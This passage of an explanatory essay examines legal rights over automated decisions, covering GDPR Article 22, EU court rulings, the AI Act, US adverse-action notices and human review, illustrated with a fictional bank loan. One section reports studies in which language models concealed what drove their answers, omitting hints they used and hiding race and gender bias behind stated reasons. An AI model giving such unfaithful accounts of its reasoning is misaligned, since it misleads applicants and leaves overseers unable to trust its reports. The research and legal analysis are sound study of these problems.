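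In a second version, a clerk sees the score and a recommendation to refuse, and signs the letter. If the clerk reads the file, has the authority to approve the loan and decides against it, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the bank needs no exception and the applicant loses the article's right to have someone intervene, although the bank may offer an appeal. If the clerk signs every recommendation without opening the file, the decision is still solely automated and the applicant keeps all the safeguards.

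The applicant receives the same letter whatever the clerk did, and the bank holds the records that would show it. Whether or not such clerks change many outcomes, the legal test gives the bank a reason to put a person in the process and gives the applicant little means of checking what that person does.

The SCHUFA judgment limits this way around the rule when the score comes from another company. If the clerk relies heavily on a SCHUFA score, the score itself can count as an automated decision even though the clerk's refusal doesn't. This is less certain for a score the bank calculates itself. The Court's broad definition of a decision seems to cover it, but part of the Court's reasoning was that people might otherwise be unable to get information about the score because one company calculates it and another uses it. A bank with its own formula has all the information.

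### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The draft would remove the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The article would instead permit solely automated decisions with significant effects only in the three existing cases. The draft would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

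"Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" permit the same decisions if the exceptions stay the same, so the change is smaller than it looks. But EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. This concern has some basis, because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly and might be less strict if the law were no longer worded as a right.

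The new test of necessity would matter more. Its business supporters consider it a useful clarification, and they have a point. People made lending decisions long before computers existed, so a lender that must show no human could do the job will almost never succeed. It would then have to ask for consent or add a clerk, and a clerk hired only to satisfy the rule wouldn't help applicants much. The Commission says the package as a whole is not meant to weaken protection (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

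In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. A lender that promises an answer within a minute needs software to keep that promise, but it chose to make the promise. A lender that takes six weeks to arrange a mortgage has plenty of time for a person to read the file. Under the Commission's wording, both lenders could say it doesn't matter that a person could have made the decision. The text would still require automation to be "necessary", but it isn't clear what would fail that test.

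The amendment could also affect rights in other laws. The EU's Platform Work Directive has its own rules on automated management and human review for people who work through apps. In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) accepts that a weaker GDPR would leave these rules in place, but thinks it could deprive workers of some of the information they need to prove a breach. This is a prediction, since the amendment's final text doesn't exist yet.

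National governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious than the Commission. The Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the second text kept the prohibition and the language of rights. But recital 38 of that text includes a version of the Commission's idea, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only possible way to make it. This would give lenders much of the flexibility they want, but on a weaker legal footing than if it were in the article itself.

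Several more drafts followed. Ireland took over the Council's presidency from Cyprus in July 2026 and circulated a proposed negotiating position on 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October. The April wording therefore indicates what governments wanted at that stage, and the agreed text may differ.

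None of this is law yet. In late October, Parliament still had to adopt its position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Talks on the final text can begin only after that, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Members of Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments. Their lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027, but Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, a Croatian business report, says there is no official date. In March, the EU's heads of government called for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies, as the Court has interpreted it.

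### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't give people a right to refuse their use. Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including creditworthiness assessments, recruitment, and decisions on public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks and design for human oversight. Among other duties, deployers must tell people when a listed system makes or assists a decision about them, under Article 26(11).

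Because of the word "assists", the act can cover the loan applicant even when a bank clerk reads every file, which Article 22 does not. But the act only applies to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. It might therefore exclude a formula that a credit committee wrote by hand, but would probably cover the same formula if it were learned from past loans.

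These protections will arrive later than the legislators first planned. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. The new timetable, as InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) sets it out, is:

- 2 August 2026 for most of the act's other provisions
- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants
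- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that serve as safety components in products already under EU safety law

InfoCom, a Greek trade publication, links the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support ready first. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* dates the vote to 16 June 2026 and lists the duty to inform people under Article 26(11) among the provisions with fixed dates. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, so this part of the Digital Omnibus is finished, unlike the proposal on Article 22.

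### How other laws divide the work

Outside the EU, legislators have chosen different ways of combining a power to refuse with a right to complain afterwards.

| Law | What it covers | Can a person refuse? | Who must act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Prohibited unless an exception applies; a person can withhold consent if the deployer relies on it | The deployer, by finding an exception |
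| EU: AI Act, Annex III | Listed high-risk AI systems, including those that assist a human | No | Provider and deployer |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Generally no; stricter limits for sensitive data | The deployer informs; the person then asks for review |
| California: privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions | Yes, with exceptions | The business gives notice; the person then opts out |
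| Colorado: AI act of 2024 | AI that is a substantial factor in consequential decisions | Not under this act | The deployer informs; the person then appeals |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Solely automated decisions with a major impact on a person's rights and interests | Yes | The person |
| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions affecting a person's interests | No, but they can request a review | The person |
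| Council of Europe AI convention | AI systems that may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No general right | The state, by providing remedies |

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Companies can now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds available for other uses of personal data, including their own legitimate interests. They must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. Decisions based on sensitive data are still subject to tighter rules, similar to the old ones. A British version of the fictional bank could send its automatic refusal without asking for consent or showing that software was necessary.

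The British text is more explicit than Article 22 about how much a clerk must contribute to a decision. A decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows. A clerk who relies almost entirely on a score may therefore not count as meaningful involvement. The law has dropped most of the prohibition on automated decisions, but this definition makes the remaining safeguards a little harder to avoid.

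California's rules come closer to a power to refuse. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the result, so the business often chooses whether people get an opt-out or an appeal. The opt-out also has exceptions for some hiring and work decisions. The state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which would remove many bank loans from these rules.

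Colorado's 2024 act focuses on what happens after an unfavorable decision. It requires deployers to notify people and, if the decision goes against them, to give reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. It also covers systems that contribute substantially to a decision without making it, so a clerk's sign-off would not by itself exempt a case. A separate state privacy law lets people opt out of some profiling. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then moved to replace it with a narrower law. The 2024 text therefore shows the original design but may not describe companies' current duties.

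China's 2021 data protection law gives people the right to an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and the right to refuse such a decision if it was made only by automated means. Unlike the GDPR, it lists no exceptions to the right to refuse. However, the person has to know about the decision and object to it, and the provision doesn't specify how a company must handle the case after a refusal. The law also forbids companies from using automated decisions to give customers unreasonably different prices or terms.

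Brazilians can ask for a review of solely automated decisions, including those that define their credit profile. The law originally required a natural person to do the review, but lawmakers removed this requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore it. A company could therefore use other software to review the decision, which would satisfy the wording of the law but might only repeat the original mistake.

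The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that people can get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, and that they can complain to an authority. Because these duties fall on states, which have some choice over how they apply the convention's aims to private companies, someone applying to a bank would still have to find a national law that binds the bank.

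## How people find out what was decided and why

Most of these laws also give people a right to information, and the other rights are hard to use without it. The applicant in the loan example has a letter saying that the bank can't offer a loan. To challenge the decision, the applicant needs to know that software made it, which data the software used, and why those data led to a refusal.

### The notice, the request and the reply

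Under the GDPR, the bank has to provide some of this before it decides. Article 13 applies to data the bank collects from the applicant, and Article 14 to data it gets elsewhere, for example from a credit agency. Both require the bank to disclose that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. Banks usually put this in a privacy notice linked from the application form. The bank hasn't scored the applicant yet, so the notice can only describe how the system works in general.

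After the refusal, the applicant can send an access request under Article 15. The bank must say whether it holds data about the applicant, supply a copy, and give information about automated decisions. Article 15 describes this information in the same words as the other two articles. The bank normally has a month to reply, with two more for complicated requests, and the first copy is free. If the bank relied on a score from a credit agency, the applicant may need to send the agency a separate request.

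These articles don't require the bank to put reasons in the refusal letter, so people who never ask may never learn them. In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) surveyed 835 people in Britain and found that 56 percent didn't know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. About 65 percent thought businesses shouldn't be allowed to make such decisions without telling people, but 77 percent had never felt the need to ask a company what it did with their data. Only about 10 percent had sent a request, and most of them were satisfied with the reply. Wulf and Seizov call this a "double transparency barrier", because people have to find out about their rights and then make the effort to use them.

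### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers disagreed for years about how much a bank has to explain when a customer asks about an automated decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that under the GDPR people have a right to know how a system works in general, but not why it decided as it did in their case. They pointed out that an explanation isn't among the safeguards in Article 22, and that only recital 71, which isn't binding, mentions one. They also argued that the notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before the decision and so can't explain it, and that Article 15 should require the same general information because it uses the same words.

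Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. People need it to use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision, so the bank has to tell them enough to do that. They also doubted that a system's general logic can be neatly separated from its individual results. In the loan example, anyone who has the formula and the applicant's three figures can calculate the score of 5.5 and see why the bank refused. This only works if the general description includes the weights. A notice that only lists income, debt and employment as factors would satisfy Wachter and her colleagues' reading, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the bank refused.

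### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's Court of Justice took up the question in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company, automatically rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of its assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and had already told her enough. It had disclosed her score and said that the calculation gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand the score. Its decision became final, but D&B supplied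 nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that the company had done enough. CK challenged that ruling, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what D&B had to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't usefully comment on a decision or contest it if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information has to be good enough to let them do both. The Court also relied on recital 71 to interpret Article 15.

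The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people wouldn't understand either. A company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complex to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

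The ruling binds other national courts that face the same question, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). But it didn't end CK's dispute, which went back to Vienna more than five years after she had first won. Most people in her position would have gone to another phone company, because a phone contract alone isn't worth such a long dispute.

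The right also has the same limit as Article 22, because the Court interpreted it for solely automated decisions. If a clerk at the fictional bank reads the file and makes the decision, the applicant can still get a copy of their data but can't use this right to demand an explanation. Wulf and Seizov describe three Amsterdam judgments from March 2021 that show how human involvement can affect what a company must explain. The court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain an algorithm that fined drivers without human involvement. It refused to order Uber to explain how it had identified drivers for dismissal over alleged fraud, because it accepted that employees had played a significant part. It also didn't require Uber to explain how it matches drivers with passengers, because it didn't consider the effect on drivers significant. In 2023, an appeal court took a different view of several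 of the dismissals, after the drivers disputed how much the employees had contributed.

### Trade secrets and checking the answer

*The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) reports that companies have often used trade secrets to block access requests. Their reason is understandable. A lender that predicts defaults better than its rivals can offer better terms, and it would lose this advantage if any rejected customer could obtain the model and pass it on.

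In the D&B case the Court didn't dismiss companies' interest in protecting trade secrets, but it ruled that a company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. This is a sensible compromise, but it only helps people who are prepared to complain when a company cites trade secrets.

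The Vienna court had wanted D&B to disclose more. Its expert thought CK should get the personal data behind each factor, the value D&B had assigned to her for each one, the mathematical formula, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For example, she might learn that everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

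The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It required an explanation that people can understand, but didn't say they must be able to verify it themselves. They can check their own data for errors, because Article 15 entitles them to a copy. To test whether the company has described its method accurately, they generally need an authority or a court to examine the material they can't see. A clear page of text is probably more useful to an ordinary applicant than a formula, but a consumer association with a statistician would prefer the formula. The ruling doesn't stop a company from offering both.

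### Three ways to explain the same refusal

"Explanation" can mean quite different things, and a company may answer a request truthfully without giving the kind of explanation the person wanted. For the loan example, the bank could write any of these:

- **How the model works in general:** "We calculate a score from your income, your debt and the years you have spent in your current job. Income and years in the job raise the score, and debt lowers it. We approve loans at a score of 8 or more."
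- **Which factors weighed in this case:** "Your income of 40,000 euros added 8 points, your debt of 15,000 euros took away 4.5, and your two years in the job added 2. Your score was 5.5."
- **What would have changed the result:** "We would have approved the loan if your debt had been about 6,600 euros, or if your income had been 52,500 euros, with everything else the same."

The first explanation helps people who want to criticise the policy. An applicant who recently left a bad employer might object that years in the job shouldn't count, but can't tell from this letter whether those years affected the decision. The second is the most useful for finding mistakes, since an applicant who owes only 5,000 euros will notice the wrong figure at once. With the correct figure, the score would be 8.5, enough for the loan. The third, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, shows people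 what to aim for.

The Court's suggestion about different data comes closest to the third kind. A bank can provide this kind of explanation without publishing its formula, even for a model with hundreds of inputs. But the bank chooses which changes to mention. If it mentions only that a higher income would have helped, the applicant won't learn that paying off part of the debt would have worked too, or discover that the debt in the file is wrong. A good reply would therefore combine the second and third kinds, which would take only a few lines for a formula this simple.

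### A wider right for high-risk systems

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A person can use it when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

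The right in Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help an applicant whose file a clerk has read. But an explanation of the system's "role" may reveal little about its weights. The bank might satisfy the article by writing that the clerk consulted a credit score, that the score was low, and that the clerk saw no reason to depart from it. It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems but relies on that chapter's definition of them, and the EU has postponed most of the chapter's duties to December 2027.

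Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For consumer loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, provides much of that right. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing. The lender has this duty even if a person also takes part in the assessment.

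### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This letter, called an adverse-action notice, must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them within 60 days. Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, explains that the lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the main factors it actually considered, including any single factor that triggered an automatic refusal.

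A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time, so the applicant learns which factor counted but not how long would have been enough. The rule doesn't set a number of reasons, but its official commentary says that listing more than four probably won't help.

Choosing the main reasons is harder than it sounds. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the fictional bank has these averages:

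| Factor | The applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Debt | −4.5 | −3 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5.5 | 8 | 10 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses the most points on debt (1.5) and income (1). Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 4 points on income and 2 on years in the job, but scores better than average on debt. So two banks could use the same formula on the same person, and one could truthfully name debt as the main reason while the other wouldn't mention it.

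In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, maintained that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. A lender can't give vague reasons because it is unable to work out better ones. The CFPB added in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that a lender may tick reasons on the official sample form only if they are specific and were the principal reasons for its decision.

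Lenders' lawyers criticised the second circular. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) objected that the CFPB was asking for far more detail than its own form, which offers reasons as broad as "unable to verify income". It also argued that the guidance had little to do with AI, since the same problem arises whenever a lender uses unusual data. Both points are fair. A lender that copied the regulator's form had some reason to feel safe, but that doesn't make the form more useful to someone who has been refused a mortgage.

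The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed the regulator's interpretation but left the law and Regulation B in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley of amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, lists three main changes, none of which concerns these letters. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular in May 2026 that again requires specific reasons from lenders with complex models. Liput's article is a trade column by the head of a company that sells risk-management services, so the report is worth confirming with the CFPB before a lender or applicant relies on it.

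Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires anyone who turns a person down because of a consumer report, including landlords, employers and insurers, to notify that person. A borrower's rights can therefore depend on how the lender obtained a record, which the borrower may not know. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history.

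From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will go further than the federal rules. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. An applicant with a wrong debt figure in their file would then see the figure, not just the word "debt".

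### What companies send back

For the second part of their study, published in May 2022, Wulf and Seizov sent real access requests to 100 companies and public bodies that they or their colleagues already had dealings with, including banks, insurers, airlines, online shops and German authorities. They asked each one whether and how it applied AI, algorithms and automated decisions to their data, and what the consequences were.

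Getting an answer was usually easy. Half of the replies arrived within 12 days, and 64 organisations answered the first message. Another 15 needed an exchange of at least four messages, often because they had sent a standard text that ignored the question about AI. The slowest reply took 112 days, longer than the law allows even with an extension. The replies ranged from 20 words to almost 12,000.

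Wulf and Seizov judged 57 of the 100 replies both clear and sufficient under the GDPR. Another 21 were clear but left out necessary information, 17 contained the information but were hard to understand, and 5 were neither clear nor sufficient. The replies dealt less well with AI. Thirty-one organisations said they didn't use automated decisions, and only 18 of the other 69 fully described what they did. Nearly a third of all replies only copied or referred to the privacy policy, which people could have read before asking.

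The sample wasn't representative, and most of these people were ordinary customers who hadn't been refused anything. A bank might answer a rejected applicant more carefully, or more cautiously if it expects a lawsuit. The researchers also had no access to the systems, so they could tell whether a reply was clear and seemed complete, but not whether it was true. Even some of the 31 denials may be wrong. One online shop said that cookies from other companies were its only automated processing of data, but its own privacy policy mentioned two other uses.

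Between December 2020 and July 2021, Custers and Heijne studied the same question by surveying the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewing experts from seven privacy organisations. Most respondents thought companies should provide most of the listed kinds of information about automated decisions, but respondents said companies rarely or never did. This evidence is less direct than sending requests to companies, because authorities mainly hear from dissatisfied people. But those people are more like the refused applicant than the researchers who wrote to companies they had no dispute with.

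Both studies predate the D&B judgment, so they can't show whether companies explain more now that the Court has told them to. The complaints that German consumer organisations collected in spring 2026, a year after the judgment, suggest that people still get vague answers in at least some cases.

### When a clear explanation is false

CK's case also shows that a readable answer isn't necessarily true. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. It indicated that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice left the facts to the Vienna court, but said D&B would have to explain any difference between the two results.

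The fictional bank could send a false letter that is easier to read than the correct one: "We gave your income, your debt and your years in the job equal weight." The applicant would conclude that earning 10,000 euros more and owing 10,000 euros less would help equally, although the first adds 2 points and the second adds 3. The applicant could not detect the mistake from the letter.

A company can mislead people about a decision without lying. If its model is too complicated to describe, it may describe a simpler version that behaves similarly for most people. Suppose a lender's model counts debt heavily against people who are new in their job and ignores it for everyone else. "Debt is our most important factor" could be a fair summary of the model as a whole, but it would be false for an applicant with ten years in the job, who might pay off a loan without improving their chances of approval.

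The problem is worse when a large language model makes or recommends the decision, because the model can also write fluent reasons for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for answers that the hint had produced.

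In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models choose job applicants for interviews and varied details that indicated race and gender. When the instructions included realistic material, such as a company description and a demand to be very selective, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percent. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, but their written reasoning didn't reveal this, so a rejected candidate who asked for the reasons would have read about qualifications and experience instead.

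Written reasoning can still show what influenced a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a model had to work through several steps to use a clue, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the clue. But a name or a hint can influence a model without the model writing anything down, and a name is the sort of influence a rejected candidate would most want to know about. The tested models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

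The bank can test its own explanations. If it tells an applicant that debt was the main reason for its decision, it can rerun the application with less debt and see whether the result changes. It can also change the name or address. Under the D&B ruling, people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, so a letter that fails such a test wouldn't comply. The applicant can't run these tests and has only the letter, so they would need a reason to doubt it before asking an authority to investigate.

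## What human review changes and what it misses

An applicant who can't test the bank's explanation may still hope somebody there checked the decision. Human review means that a person examines a system's output and has the authority to change it. A clerk can do this before the refusal goes out, or an employee can reopen the case after the applicant objects. A check before the refusal also covers people who would never object, and for them the clerk is the only person who might notice a mistake.

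### What reaches the reviewer

The fictional bank's clerk might see a score of 5.5, a threshold of 8, a recommendation to refuse the loan and a button to confirm the refusal. The screen doesn't show the applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. To learn more, the clerk has to open the full file or phone the applicant while other applications wait.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check how a language model had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on answers where they expected the model to go wrong, but this required knowing the model's weaknesses. The study looked at what reviewers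 need from their screens and didn't measure how many wrong marks they caught.

Being allowed to change a system's output also helps little if employers discourage reviewers from doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. The category determined how much support a person got. Advisers could change it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

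Reviewers usually risk more by disagreeing with the software than by agreeing. A clerk who approves a loan against the recommendation has to explain the decision if the borrower stops paying, but probably nobody finds out if the clerk confirms a mistaken refusal. Targets can make this worse. According to the EDPS, many employees in Australia's robo-debt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, partly because managers cared more about the number of notices than about their accuracy.

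### What the law requires of a review

Under the GDPR, a bank that wants to avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions needs a reviewer with real influence over the outcome. Under the 2018 European guidelines, companies should also record how much people take part in a decision and at what stage. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator added that reviewers should weigh the recommendation and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. A clerk who follows this advice would have to consider an applicant's new job, for example. But neither text sets a minimum time per file or a number of mistakes a reviewer should catch.

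Article 14 of the AI Act approaches review through the design of the system. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking
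- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles are among the duties postponed to December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to check each decision. A bank might therefore comply with it by having one well-trained employee supervise thousands of automatic refusals, although each refusal would still be solely automated under the GDPR. The exception is remote biometric identification, for example by facial recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

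### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly when people control a system that acts largely on its own. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that the term still has no universally accepted definition. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

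Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A well-known image classifier failed this test because it distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A lender's model would fail in the same way if it refused people who applied at night because such applicants had often defaulted. It might be right most of the time, but it would refuse a night-time applicant who had just paid off every debt. The lender checks applicants to find out whether they can repay, and the model wouldn't be responding to that reason.

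Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it has, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. If the bank's programmers know that the model works badly for self-employed people but think the clerks are responsible, and the clerks accept responsibility but overestimate what the model can do, nobody meets the condition.

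On this account, a clerk's signature is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A clerk who confirms every decision adds no control. A system could decide on its own and still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and a manager understands it and answers for it. The bank could also improve its control by limiting where it uses the model, for example by sending all self-employed applicants to its staff.

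But the definition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A model that reliably carries out a lender's wish to avoid anyone who has been ill could meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but doesn't guarantee one. An applicant may therefore have no practical control over a decision made by a system that the lender controls very well.

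### What happens when people use scores

Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores in a series of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes one experiment, for which they built a model from the court records of 47,141 American defendants whom judges had released before trial. The model used a defendant's age, type of offence and past record to predict whether they would be arrested again or miss their trial. Some participants made the same prediction with the model's help, and others made predictions about loans in the same way. The help made people more accurate under almost every condition, but they couldn't judge the model's accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better.

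The participants also used the model in a racially biased way. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) had reported the same problem in an earlier experiment, in which people responded to the model's predictions by raising their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. A model that treats two groups alike can therefore still lead to unequal decisions when people use it.

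A later experiment tested whether seeing a score only improves people's risk estimates or also changes how much risk they accept. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 people decide whether to release defendants before trial or approve government home-improvement loans. They analysed participants' risk estimates separately from their decisions. If two people both think an applicant has a 20 percent chance of defaulting, but the one who saw a score is more likely to refuse the loan, the difference can't come from a better estimate.

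The score made estimates more accurate, but it also made people more cautious. In the loan setting, they became less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which cut government aid by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial setting, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. If clerks behave the same way, a bank that starts showing them scores may tighten its lending policy without anyone deciding to.

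These participants were not judges or loan officers, so professionals may react differently. Green and Chen argue that judges and people who work in finance share many of the same biases, and they point to studies of American courts. Judges in several places often rejected a risk tool's recommendations to release defendants, so detention fell less than expected. The judges readily disagreed with the tool, so this isn't automation bias. It still challenges the idea that human review improves results, because reviewers can accept too many recommendations of one kind and reject too many of another.

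A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them reduced performance on decision tasks but improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also improved performance when people were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI was better.

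Wilson and colleagues suggest that improved models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a model improves from 90 to 96 percent accuracy, and the same model with a reviewer improves from 92 to 94 percent. The reviewer used to raise accuracy and now lowers it, but applicants still get more correct decisions than before. The meta-analysis is also out of date, since it covers people working with older systems. Its most useful lesson is probably that a reviewer needs information the model lacks, such as that an applicant has a new job.

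### When the advice is wrong

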